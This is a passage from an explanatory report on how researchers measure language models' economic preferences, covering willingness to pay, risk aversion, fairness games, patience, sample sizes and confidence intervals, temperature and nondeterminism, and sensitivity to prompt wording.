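Some disagreement remains no matter how the choices are matched with the prices. In the invented pair, the model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 20% of the time, so at least 60% of the matched answers must conflict. This minimum, |s − q|, averaged 34.2% at the lowest reasoning setting and 27.1% at the highest, a fall of 7 points, while total disagreement fell by almost 18. More reasoning therefore helped mainly by making each kind of answer more consistent, and did less to make the choices agree with the prices.

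Each question may draw attention to a different part of the gamble, an explanation psychologists also give for people. A choice makes the chance of winning stand out, while a price makes the prize stand out because both are in dollars. Or the models may be reproducing the result from accounts of the human experiments in their training data. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because the gambles were so similar to the originals. Incompetence is a less likely cause, because the rate of disagreement was low on the eight check pairs.

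The parallel with people isn't exact, because Lichtenstein and Slovic found reversals within individuals, whereas here the choices and the prices came from separate conversations. A model that could see its own choice might set its prices to match. The write-up is also one person's draft. Still, many businesses use models through separate requests. A company might ask in one request which of two sales leads to call first, and in another what each lead is worth, and the two answers could rank the leads in opposite orders.

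### Turning many choices into a price

Researchers can also infer a price from the choices a model makes. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, told three models to book a hotel room for a user. They described rooms by view, floor, access to the hotel club, contents of the free minibar, a guest smartphone, cancellation terms and price, which ranged from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. Combining these features gives 480 possible rooms, which they paired at random into 240 choices. They set the temperature to 0 and gave each model every pair in both orders. The method estimates the trade-off that best explains all the answers to these 240 different questions.

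The tool for this is the logit model. It gives each room a value V, the sum of its features, each multiplied by a coefficient b, and assumes that the probability of choosing room A over room B is

P(A) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B)), where V = b_1·x_1 + … + b_k·x_k + b_price·price.

This has the same form as the formula for token probabilities, with values in place of logits. A statistics program finds the coefficients that fit the choices best. Club access then adds b_club to a room's value, and a price increase of m dollars changes it by b_price·m, where b_price is normally negative. The two cancel when

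m = −b_club / b_price,

so this ratio is the most the model would pay for the club.

Reusens and colleagues first divided each feature by its standard deviation, so the ratio has to be converted back into dollars. For GPT-4o, the coefficients were 3.72 for the club and −3.12 for the price. The standard deviation was about HK$566 for the price and 0.5 for the club, which a room either has or lacks. The willingness to pay is therefore 3.72/3.12 × 566/0.5, or about HK$1,350. The results for the other features, in Hong Kong dollars, stand beside those for human guests from a 2015 study of a medium-sized Hong Kong hotel, which supplied the design:

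| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor view instead of city view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models paid more than the guests for the club and for free cancellation, and less for the view. Llama's figures for the first two are extrapolations, because they exceed HK$1,600, the largest price difference between any two rooms in the experiment. Its figure of HK$1,874 for the club is more safely read as showing that the club outweighed any price difference on offer. The estimates also depend on presentation, since cutting the mention of breakfast and cocktails from the club's description roughly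 halved what the models would pay for it.

Information about the user moved the prices much further. When the prompt showed three earlier bookings in which the user had taken the more expensive room, the value of club access rose by a factor of 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini. When the prompt described a business traveler whose company paid for everything, Gemini's estimated value for club access was HK$92,562. The method divides by the price coefficient, and when someone else pays, price hardly affects the choice, so the coefficient approaches zero and the ratio becomes enormous. When the user was instead a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini took the cheaper room every time, so there was no trade-off to estimate. Gemini's choices were sensible given its instructions in both cases, but they could not be used to estimate a meaningful price.

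### The price of risk

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* applies the same ratio to investments. Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave 12 models pairs of portfolios, each described by its expected annual return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", so the next token was the choice and the models could not reason first. Buchanan and Foster read the logits of "A" and "B" directly for the seven open-weight models. The five closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 400 pairs 20 times in each order, for a total of 16,000 requests per model.

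They assumed that a portfolio with an expected return of μ percent and a standard deviation of σ percent has the value

V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ².

The number β is how many percentage points of return the model gives up to avoid one unit of R, so a higher β means more risk aversion. Like willingness to pay, β is a ratio of two coefficients, here the ones for risk and return. The scale κ converts differences in value into differences between logits.

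A choice between two portfolios from the tested range shows what the estimates imply. The cautious portfolio has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, so its R is 464. The bold one has 14% and 40%, so its R is 1,796. The bold portfolio's expected return is 6 points higher and its R is 1,332 higher, so a model prefers it if β is below 6/1,332, or 0.0045. Qwen3-8B, with a β of 0.0031, therefore prefers the bold portfolio, while Ministral 3 8B, from the French company Mistral, prefers the cautious one because its β is 0.0114. Using the two models' scales (0.311 and 0.098), the formula predicts that Qwen would choose the bold portfolio about 64% of the time and Ministral about 29%.

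A choice share depends on the model's scale, κ, as well as on how much it values each option. Google's Gemma 4 had a κ of 1.48, and Llama 3.1 8B had a κ of 0.039. A difference in value that leads Gemma 4 to choose the same option in almost every sample leaves Llama close to an even split. A share near 50% can therefore come from a model that values the options equally or from one with a clear ranking and a small κ. Testing a single pair of options can't show which is the case.

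All 12 models were risk averse, but their values of β differed by a factor of almost four. They also met several basic standards of consistency. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favored it. When a model ranked portfolio a over b and b over c, it also ranked a over c in at least 86% of cases, and usually in more than 95%.

The models' choices depended on how the options were listed. Two identical portfolios should each get half of the choices, but most models strongly favored one position. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both should leave the odds between the first two unchanged, but it often changed them. Gemma 4's average score on this test corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15, which would turn an even split into 94% against 6%. For Llama 3.1 8B the factor was about 1.2. A forced choice about what to sell has the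 same weakness, since adding a clearly worse third product could change how the first two compare. Buchanan and Foster point out that the order of preference mostly stayed the same under such changes, so the instability appears mainly when two options are close.

They also showed that training can set the risk attitude. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of 0.0001 and another towards 0.0045, then measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on pairs the model had not seen. Both results are close to their targets but outside the reported margin of error. A developer can therefore change the default attitude, at least for portfolios and one-token answers. They leave largely open whether the attitude survives when a model reasons at length.

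### Dividing a sum

Questions about money can also test how a model weighs its own gain against someone else's. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) put such questions to ten open-weight models. Three of the four economists are at the US Federal Reserve, but the paper presents the results as preliminary and as their own views, not the Federal Reserve's.

In the study's main game, Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money. If B accepts, they split the pot that way. If B refuses, A keeps all of it. A can't lose by offering nothing, so a purely selfish player would do that. Each model played A and gave about 120 answers. Most offers were near half, but Google's Gemma 3 always offered nothing. The size of the pot made almost no difference to the share offered.

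Cook and colleagues take this as evidence of an aversion to unequal outcomes, and measure it with a standard formula. If A loses α dollars of satisfaction for every dollar by which A's share exceeds B's, then keeping a pot of one dollar is worth 1 − α to A and splitting it equally is worth 0.5. A therefore prefers the equal split when α is above 0.5. They estimated α at about 0.2 for Llama 4 Maverick and between 1.5 and 3.7 for the other models for which they could estimate it. They cite estimates of inequality aversion in people between 0.4 and 0.5.

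The models' stated reasons cast doubt on this reading. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by noting that offers of 40% to 50% "are commonly accepted". But A has no reason to care about acceptance in this game, because A keeps everything if B refuses. Acceptance matters in the more famous ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Gemma 3 made the same mistake when it defended its selfish offer as a bet that B would take something over nothing. These models may have answered as if they were playing the ultimatum game, which is familiar from the economics literature. If so, part of the apparent generosity is a misreading. The estimate of α doesn't account for this, because it is based on the assumption that A expects B to accept any offer.

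Offers also varied greatly with the role in the prompt. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1% when it advised Player A, and about 44% when the prompt said "You are Player A". Llama 4 Scout moved from 1% to 45%. Cook and colleagues attribute the difference to the perspective. However, only their advisor prompt reminded the model that Player A's objective was to get as many points as possible, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models responded to the role or to the goal.

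Two models, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 (from the research institute AllenAI), ignored the reminder as well. Both advised Player A to give away a little over half, which is poor advice for someone who wants the most points. If a model can't pursue a goal stated in the prompt, its choices without a stated goal are weak evidence of what it values.

The story around the game also changed the models' answers. In one version, a currency trader can offer an institutional buyer a discount of p on a holding worth $201,000, and gets the full market value if the buyer declines. The arithmetic is the same as in the original game, but most models moved towards the selfish answer, and both Llama 4 models offered no discount. Where the models wrote out their reasoning, Cook and colleagues saw that they relied less on the literature on bargaining games in this version. The trading version is more relevant to this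 report because it involves a sale, and it suggests that generosity in a parlor game doesn't carry over to selling.

### Waiting for a better offer

A seller also has to decide when to stop waiting. Cook and colleagues tested this with a job search in which a worker gets unemployment benefit every day, along with one job offer at a random wage. Accepting an offer fixes the worker's income for good. The lowest wage that a worker accepts reveals the discount factor, which is how much a dollar tomorrow is worth today. Suppose the benefit is $100 a day, today's offer is $150, and an offer of $200 is certain tomorrow. With a discount factor of d, accepting is worth 150/(1 − d) and waiting is worth 100 + 200d/(1 − d). The two are equal when d is 0.5. (This simplifies the experiment, in which future wages were uncertain and the game could end on any day.)

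The models' average discount factors were between about 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.5, a worker is close to accepting $150 a day for life rather than waiting one day for $200 a day. Cook and colleagues describe such models as impatient and note that people are far more patient. But the prompt told the models to maximize their lifetime income, so the only reason to discount later income was the risk that the game would end. A low discount factor here looks more like a mistake in following the instruction than a preference for early money.

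Two other versions recast the worker as a seller who owns a good or a financial instrument and receives offers for it. Mistral Small 3.1 had a discount factor of about 0.18 as the seller of the financial instrument and 0.64 as a job seeker. Phi 4 showed the reverse pattern, with 0.58 as the seller and 0.20 as the job seeker. The decision had the same structure in both roles, so neither of a model's two discount factors describes its patience in general.

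*EconEvals*, a set of tests for economic decisions, addresses this difficulty by scoring competence separately from preference. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) give each model three scores. The litmus score measures how the model trades one goal against another, such as money now against more money later. The reliability score measures how consistent its choices are. The competency score measures how well it does on the same or a very similar task when the prompt replaces the conflicting goals with a single clear one. A model with a low competency score is in the same position as OLMo 2 as an adviser, and its litmus score is weak evidence of its preferences.

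Fish and colleagues tested patience with separate single questions, and the litmus score barely changed when they repeated the test with 36 variants of the prompt. Framing had large effects in the job search, perhaps because the experiments differed. Fish and colleagues made small changes to the prompt, whereas Cook and colleagues replaced a job with a market. Fish and colleagues also tested leading models released between May 2024 and November 2025, and the newer ones generally scored higher on both competency and reliability. Cook and colleagues mostly used small models that run on a single processor, and the larger models in their sample behaved more coherently. A stable patience score is plausible for a strong model given small changes in wording, but much less plausible for a weak model given a new setting.

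*EconEvals* also includes a pricing task with a right answer. The model sets prices over 100 rounds without knowing the demand, sees the result of each round, and has to find the most profitable prices. Newer models generally did better on this task too. Asking once for a selling price tests something different, because the model gets no feedback and has to rely on what it already associates with the product. A model could name poor prices when asked once and still find good ones after several rounds of feedback.

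### Does the buyer change the price?

To test whether the buyer affects the price a model proposes, a researcher needs two prompts that differ only in how they describe the buyer. If the proposed prices differ by more than chance would explain, the description caused the difference. The trading version of the division game can't isolate the buyer's effect, because it changed the buyer, the goods and the setting together.

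Cook and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with a small private sale. The user has returned from Japan with yen and can exchange them for their full value in dollars at an exchange service. Someone moving to Japan wants to buy the yen, and the user asks what discount to offer. The buyer is an acquaintance in one version and the user's best friend in the other. Five models gave 80 answers each. The amount of money varied, and some prompts also asked for a rationale.

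The table shows the estimated discount for an acquaintance when the prompt didn't ask for a rationale, and how much the discount changed for a best friend.

| Model | Discount for an acquaintance | Change for a best friend (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 53% | −1.4 |
| OLMo 2 | 39% | +1.8 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 16% | −2.1 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 13% | −0.9 |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0 |

None of the changes is distinguishable from chance, although the samples are too small to rule out a difference of several points. Asking OLMo 2 for its rationale, a detail of the answer format, had a far larger effect than the friendship did, lowering its discount by 21 points.

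The same null result means different things for different models. Gemma 3 treated both buyers as a profit-seeking seller would, since the exchange service pays the full value anyway. Phi 4 proposed giving either buyer more than half of the money. Few people would do that for an acquaintance, so Phi 4 may have misunderstood what p stood for. If so, its answers don't show whether it has a preference between the buyers.

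Friendship is also an ordinary reason for a discount, so a price difference would not have shown unfairness. The same design can test for discrimination if the two prompts differ only in a first name that suggests a gender or an ethnic group. It could also show whether a model would charge small businesses and freelancers, the two most common buyers in the invented example, the same price for the same template.

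Researchers can also vary the description of the person making the offer. In the game of dividing a pot, Cook and colleagues told the models to think like one of 60 fictional people, such as a 54-year-old secretary with a competitive streak, and collected about 25,000 answers per model. The choice of person explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for each of the other six models. Those six tended to offer a nearly equal split whichever character they played, and to justify it in that character's voice. For example, Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, offered 45% and said this matched its professional values.

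## How many samples are enough?

In the invented example, 62 of 100 replies named a digital product. A second batch of 100, with the same prompt and model, might contain 57 or 66, because each reply is a random draw. The true share is the one an endless run would approach, and larger samples tend to give shares closer to it. Researchers have used very different sample sizes, from eight answers per prompt in Parikh's census to about 120 per model in Cook and colleagues' main game.

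### From a count to an interval

Score each reply 1 if it names a digital product and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the true share. The average score is then p. A reply's squared distance from that average is (1 − p)² with probability p, and p² with probability 1 − p. The expected squared distance, called the variance, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Variances of independent draws add up, so the total of n scores has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get a share divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured share and the true one:

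SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Since nobody knows p, researchers use the observed share in its place. For 62 of 100 samples, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38/100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. According to the central limit theorem, averages of many independent draws approximately follow a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its center. The 95% interval is therefore 62% plus or minus 9.5 points. If the researcher repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true share.

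*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended this calculation to AI researchers, who at the time mostly published test scores with no margin of error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) objected that the calculation works badly on small samples. In simulated tests with 100 questions and a known true score, the 95% intervals contained that score only 92.5% of the time.

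The problem is easiest to see when all or nearly all the replies agree. If 9 of 10 agree, the interval runs from 71% to 109%. The author checklist in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) warns against symmetric error bars that extend past the possible values. If all the replies agree, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so three identical replies would look as conclusive as 3,000.

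Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. It contains every candidate value of p that lies within z standard errors of the observed share p̂, where the standard error comes from the candidate and not from p̂:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² · p(1 − p)/n.

Solving this quadratic for p gives the two ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

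With z = 1.96, the center of the interval is the share you get after adding about two replies with the label and two without it. For 62 of 100, the interval is about 52% to 71%, almost the same as before. For 6 of 10, it is about 31% to 83%, so six of ten isn't enough to conclude that most replies name a digital product. For 100 of 100, it is 96% to 100%, which is a more cautious reading of the unanimous results that Horton and colleagues got from GPT-4.

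Another recommended option is a Bayesian interval, which treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any replies are counted. If x of n replies give the answer being measured, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x). For 62 of 100 replies, this also gives an interval of 52% to 71%.

The Wilson interval for an observed share of 60% narrows slowly as the sample grows:

| Samples | 95% interval | Width in points |
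|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% to 83% | 52 |
| 30 | 42% to 75% | 33 |
| 100 | 50% to 69% | 19 |
| 400 | 55% to 65% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 57% to 63% | 6 |

The width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as many samples. Ten samples are enough to tell an answer the model nearly always gives from one it rarely gives. Claims about a majority usually need a hundred or more, and a claim that depends on a few percentage points needs a thousand or more.

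### An answer that never appears

Suppose none of the 100 replies in the invented example named a physical object, such as firewood. The true share could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no such reply in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves this chance at 5% or more satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If an answer never appears in n samples, the 95% upper bound on its true share, p, is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 100 samples the upper bound is about 3%, so a model that never suggested firewood in those samples might still suggest it to one user in 40. (The Wilson interval for 0 of 100 ends slightly higher, at 3.7%, because it allows for errors in both directions.) The same equation gives the number of samples needed to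 catch a rare answer. An answer with a true share of 1% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 299 samples.

Claude Fable 5 named gouda eight times out of eight in Parikh's census. If the model names gouda in a share p of all conversations, the probability of getting gouda eight times out of eight is p⁸, which is above 5% for any p above 69%. The model may therefore name a different cheese in as many as three conversations out of ten.

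### One run and ten runs

*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, Opper AI, early 2026) compared single runs with repeated ones. Wunderlich told each model that the user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 50 meters away, and asked whether to walk or drive. The models had to pick one, with no system prompt and each provider's default settings. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The test measures correctness, not preference, but chance affects both kinds of answer in the same way.

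On a single run, 11 of the 53 models answered correctly. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times, and only five were right all ten times. The single run also ranked two models in the wrong order. Perplexity's Sonar was right on that run but wrong on all ten later ones, while Zhipu's GLM-4.7 was wrong at first and then right six times out of ten.

Overall, correct answers made up 21% of the single runs and 20% of the 530 repeated runs. One sample from each of many models can therefore give a fair estimate for the group, even when it is misleading about individual models.

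Ten runs also leave more doubt than Wunderlich's conclusions suggest. A score of 0 of 10 is compatible with a true share of up to 26%, so it doesn't establish his claim that 33 models never get the question right and that the correct answer isn't accessible to them. One of the 33, Sonar, had already answered correctly once. He also ranks two models that scored 8 of 10 above a sample of 10,000 people, 71.5% of whom chose to drive. The Wilson interval for 8 of 10 is 49% to 94%, so those two models could be better or worse than people. For 10 of 10, the interval starts at 72%, just above the human figure.

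### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model names a digital product in 50 of 100 replies, 12 points fewer than the first. Both shares contain random error, and the variances add up even though the researcher subtracts one share from the other:

SE = √(p̂_A(1 − p̂_A)/n_A + p̂_B(1 − p̂_B)/n_B) = √(0.00236 + 0.00250) = 0.070.

The 95% interval for the gap is 12 points plus or minus 13.7, or about −2 to +26, so the models might not differ at all or might differ by a quarter of all replies. The Bayesian calculation in Bowyer and colleagues' paper also gives a probability of about 96% that the first model has the higher true share. The interval still includes zero because it leaves 2.5% on each side, so it would exclude zero only if that probability passed about 97.5%.

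Two models' separate intervals can overlap even when the interval for the gap between them excludes zero, so the common shortcut of checking for overlap is too strict. If the first model had named a digital product 64 times, its interval would be 54% to 73% and the second model's would be 40% to 60%. These overlap, but the interval for the gap would be 0.4 to 27.6 points.

Miller gives a formula for planning such a comparison. For a single question, the number of replies needed from each model is

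n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / δ²,

where δ is the true gap and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting it. A gap between 62% and 50% requires about 265 replies per model. A gap between 55% and 50% requires about 1,560.

### Searching for the largest gap

These calculations assume that the researcher chose the comparison before looking at the results. Each test of two identical models has a 5% chance of showing a difference by accident. With ten labels to compare, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, if the tests were independent. (Shares of one total aren't fully independent, so this is approximate.)

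Ranking many models makes sampling error more misleading. If 20 models each have a 50% chance of naming a digital product in any reply, and we sample each one 100 times, the standard error is 5 points. The highest and lowest of 20 draws from a bell curve are on average about 3.7 standard errors apart, so the top and bottom models would differ by about 19 points. That gap would count as real under the ordinary formula, and a report could claim that one model recommends digital products far more often than another when the difference is only sampling error.

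One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so each pair gets a threshold of 0.026%, and a gap has to exceed about 26 points to count. This protects well against false findings but misses many real differences. It is often better to use the scan to find candidates and then draw new samples for the pair that stood out, because a gap that came from luck will mostly disappear in the new samples.

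In the car-wash test, Sonar gave one correct answer, then ten wrong ones. If its rate of correct answers stayed constant, the chance of that sequence is at most 3.5%, whatever the rate. This would suggest that something had changed between the runs if Sonar were the only model tested, but it stands out among 53 models because its reversal was the most extreme.

### Stopping when the answers agree

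The leaner protocol for everyday advice, which ends a run once the first answers match, comes from a project called Artificial Advice. The project doesn't publish how many answers must match. As a hypothetical example, a run could stop after three identical answers and otherwise continue to ten.

Suppose a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. Three samples all give the first answer with probability 0.7³, or 34%. In about a third of runs, the researcher would therefore report that the model always gives that answer, although three in ten users would get the other one. In another 0.3³, or 3%, of runs, all three samples give the less common answer. These errors don't cancel out over many runs, because the share reported for whichever answer leads in each run averages about 79% instead of 70%.

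Sampling until one answer stands out creates a different error. Suppose a model is evenly split between templates and tutoring, and the researcher stops as soon as either answer is three ahead. One answer will eventually lead by three, after nine samples on average. A run that ends at nine has a count of 6 to 3, which makes the even split look like a two-to-one preference. A second run is just as likely to favor the other answer.

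Fixing the number of samples in advance avoids both problems. If that costs too much, the researcher can at least publish the stopping rule and the number of samples behind each result. A result of three out of three has a Wilson interval of 44% to 100%, which a reader can't work out from "100%" alone.

### Temperature changes the share itself

Lowering the temperature makes the replies agree more, but it also changes what the samples measure, so closer agreement doesn't mean a more precise result. When two answers differ by a single token, sampling at temperature T raises the odds between them to the power 1/T. An answer with a 60% share at temperature 1 has odds of 1.5 to 1, so its share is 55% at temperature 2, 69% at 0.5, 79% at 0.3 and 100% at zero.

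Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, and shows that doing so can shift an average over many questions. In his example, the probability of a correct answer at temperature 1 is spread evenly across the questions from one third to one, so the average score is two thirds. At temperature zero, the model always gives the more likely answer to each question. That answer is correct for the three quarters of questions where the probability of a correct answer was above one half, so the average score rises to three quarters. Lowering the temperature to zero removes the noise within each question but makes the variance between questions about five times as large.

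Sampling at temperature zero removes the variation that shows how strongly a model prefers an answer. A model that gives an answer 51% of the time at a higher temperature and one that gives it 99% of the time both give the same answer at temperature zero.

At temperature zero, a model may not give its most common answer, because the most likely first word may belong to a less common answer. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Templates" 30% of the time, "Tutoring" 25%, "Lessons" 25% and "Private" (as in "private classes") 20%. It chooses some form of tutoring 70% of the time, but at temperature zero it always chooses templates.

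Reasoning settings change the share in another way. When a model reasons first, the probability of the answer x is an average over the chains of reasoning r that it might write:

π(x) = Σ_r P(r) · P(x | r).

Allowing more reasoning, or switching it off, changes which chains are likely and so can change the answer. In the car-wash test, xAI's Grok-4-1 was right 8 times out of 10 with reasoning and 0 times without it. Perplexity's models showed the opposite pattern, with Sonar Pro right 4 times out of 10 and Sonar Reasoning Pro 0 times. The models in each pair may differ in other ways, but these results are enough reason to report the reasoning setting beside every share and not to pool results across settings.

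### Why replies can differ at temperature zero

In theory, the same prompt at temperature zero always gives the same reply. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test of this in which a large Qwen3 model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

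The cause is that computers keep a limited number of digits when they add, so the order of addition can change the sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using the service. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which slightly changes the logits. When two tokens are almost tied, this change can reverse their ranking, and the texts then diverge.

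According to Thinking Machines, the computation that produces a reply doesn't normally depend on the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, although that is a popular explanation for the differences. After its engineers rewrote the relevant operations to add in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the improved version of the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds with the standard software to 42.

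Small differences in phrasing usually don't change the label a researcher gives an answer. But if two products are nearly tied at the token that decides between them, the share each receives at temperature zero depends partly on how busy the servers were. Requests sent in the same minute may face similar traffic, which may violate the usual confidence interval's assumption that samples are independent.

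### What the interval covers

A researcher who asks a model 28 questions about money may want to draw conclusions about how it answers questions about money in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. NIST, the US standards institute that published the paper, explains in *New Report* (2026) that the broader claim needs a wider interval because a different selection of questions would have given a different result. A difference between two models can therefore be clear on the fixed set but uncertain across all similar questions.

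Suppose the share of replies giving a particular answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, and a researcher makes 1,000 requests. For a claim about all similar questions, Miller's formulas give a standard error of 1.6 points with one sample for each of 1,000 questions, 3.2 points with ten samples for each of 100 questions, and 9.2 points with 100 samples for each of ten questions. Treating the replies as 1,000 independent draws gives 1.6 points in all three cases, which is too low for the second and third.

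The Bitcoin Policy Institute's 48.3% is based on 9,072 replies, which would give a margin of error of one percentage point if they were independent draws. But the replies come from only 28 scenarios, and the answers varied widely between the uses of money.

Official guidance is moving towards recommending that evaluators state these limits. In January 2026 NIST invited comments on a draft, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid applying results beyond their intended scope. Under the checklist in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, authors should likewise state which sources of variation their error bars capture.

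If 62 of 100 samples fall in one category, the 95% interval around that share accounts only for chance variation between samples from one prompt and one model version at fixed settings. Suppose that other reasonable choices of wording, labeller or date typically shift the share by 5 points from its average over all such choices. The interval from 100 samples would then contain that average about 83% of the time instead of 95%. With 10,000 samples, the interval would be only two points wide and would contain the average about 15% of the time.

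## How far does the wording decide the answer?

In the invented example, all 100 samples answer the prompt "Name one thing you would sell and who would buy it". Another researcher could ask "What would you sell, and to whom?" and think she was repeating the experiment. The table sorts the changes that might change the 62% share for digital products. The examples in its right-hand column are made up for illustration.

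| Kind of change | Illustrative variant |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "If you sold one thing, what would it be, and who is the customer?" |
| Order of the questions | "Name a group of customers and one thing you would sell them" |
| Order and letters of options | "(A) tutoring or (B) templates?" instead of "(A) templates or (B) tutoring?" |
| Example in the question | "Name one thing you would sell, such as an e-book, and who would buy it" |
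| Role | "Name one thing a person could sell and who would buy it" |
| No demand for one answer | "Is there anything you would sell, and who might buy it?" |
| System prompt | The original question, after "You are a blunt business coach" |
| Language | The original question in French |

### Paraphrase against context

Paraphrase may matter less than the task around the question. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. It had five models choose between pairs of countries on six traits, such as which has better vibes or a higher life expectancy. The prompt contained either the question alone or the same question inside a task to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. The models could reason briefly before choosing. Each model saw all 105 pairs of 15 countries 20 times in each order, for every trait and context, which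 comes to 126,000 prompts per model.

A statistical test then compared the model's choices for each trait across each pair of contexts. For Llama 3.3 70B, they differed significantly in 22 of 60 comparisons. Paraphrasing the prompt produced 3 significant differences in 30 comparisons, and changing the temperature produced 8 in 150. If the threshold lets through one false positive in 20, chance alone would produce about 3 significant differences for context, 1.5 for paraphrase and 7.5 for temperature, so only context produced many more than chance would. These counts show how often the test detected a difference, but not how large the difference was.

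In a second experiment, models chose between 50 outcomes in five contexts, and Trhlik and colleagues fitted a value to each outcome. The outcomes included gaining or owing sums of money, saving animals and preventing deaths. The broad ranking hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed a lot. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate in any context was 2.47 times the lowest. The typical ratio between any two contexts was 1.55.

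Money wasn't a reliable reference point either, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 ordered the money outcomes quite differently in some contexts (the lowest rank correlation was 0.60). This was partly because it gave more weight to debts when writing for Reddit.

The bare question drew formal, essay-like reasoning with more hedging than any of the four writing tasks. Its rankings often differed more from those of the writing tasks than the writing tasks' rankings differed from each other. The share measured with a bare selling question may therefore not carry over to a user who asks for "a post about what I'd sell if I had to start again". Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's leaning changes or only its prediction of what the reader expects.

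Their test was a choice between two named countries, where rewording the question is less able to change the answer than it is in a question about a price. The test is therefore not enough to conclude that paraphrase is harmless.

### The price of an hour, asked eleven ways

In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models, all old by now, to decide whether a user who had arrived at an appointment should wait longer in return for part of the price back, which amounts to selling time. The models answered yes or no to 100 rewards between €0.10 and €1,000, five times each at temperature 1. The researchers fitted a logit curve to the answers to estimate the reward at which a model accepts half the time.

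The team then changed the prompt in ten ways. The table shows four of the models' asking prices, in euros, for a 60-minute wait under some of these changes.

| Prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, about "the user" | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.82 | 5.32 |
| English, from the user ("I just arrived") | 1.19 | 0.92 | 4.41 | 2.49 |
| French | 0.37 | 6.14 | 3.95 | 7.40 |
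| Dutch | 0.52 | 1.72 | 2.59 | 10.88 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | over 1,000 | 4.26 | 4.76 |

Moving to the first person raised Gemini's price sixfold and halved GPT-4o's. It also reversed the order of GPT-4o and DeepSeek: GPT-4o asked more than DeepSeek in the third person and less in the first. A claim that one model values people's time more than another would therefore depend on a pronoun. (The first-person version also opened with a request for help with the decision, so the model's job changed along with the grammar.)

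The effect of language differed between models. GPT-4o's price doubled in Dutch and fell slightly in Chinese. Llama's price in Chinese exceeded the top of the range, which looks more like a general refusal of the offer than a price.

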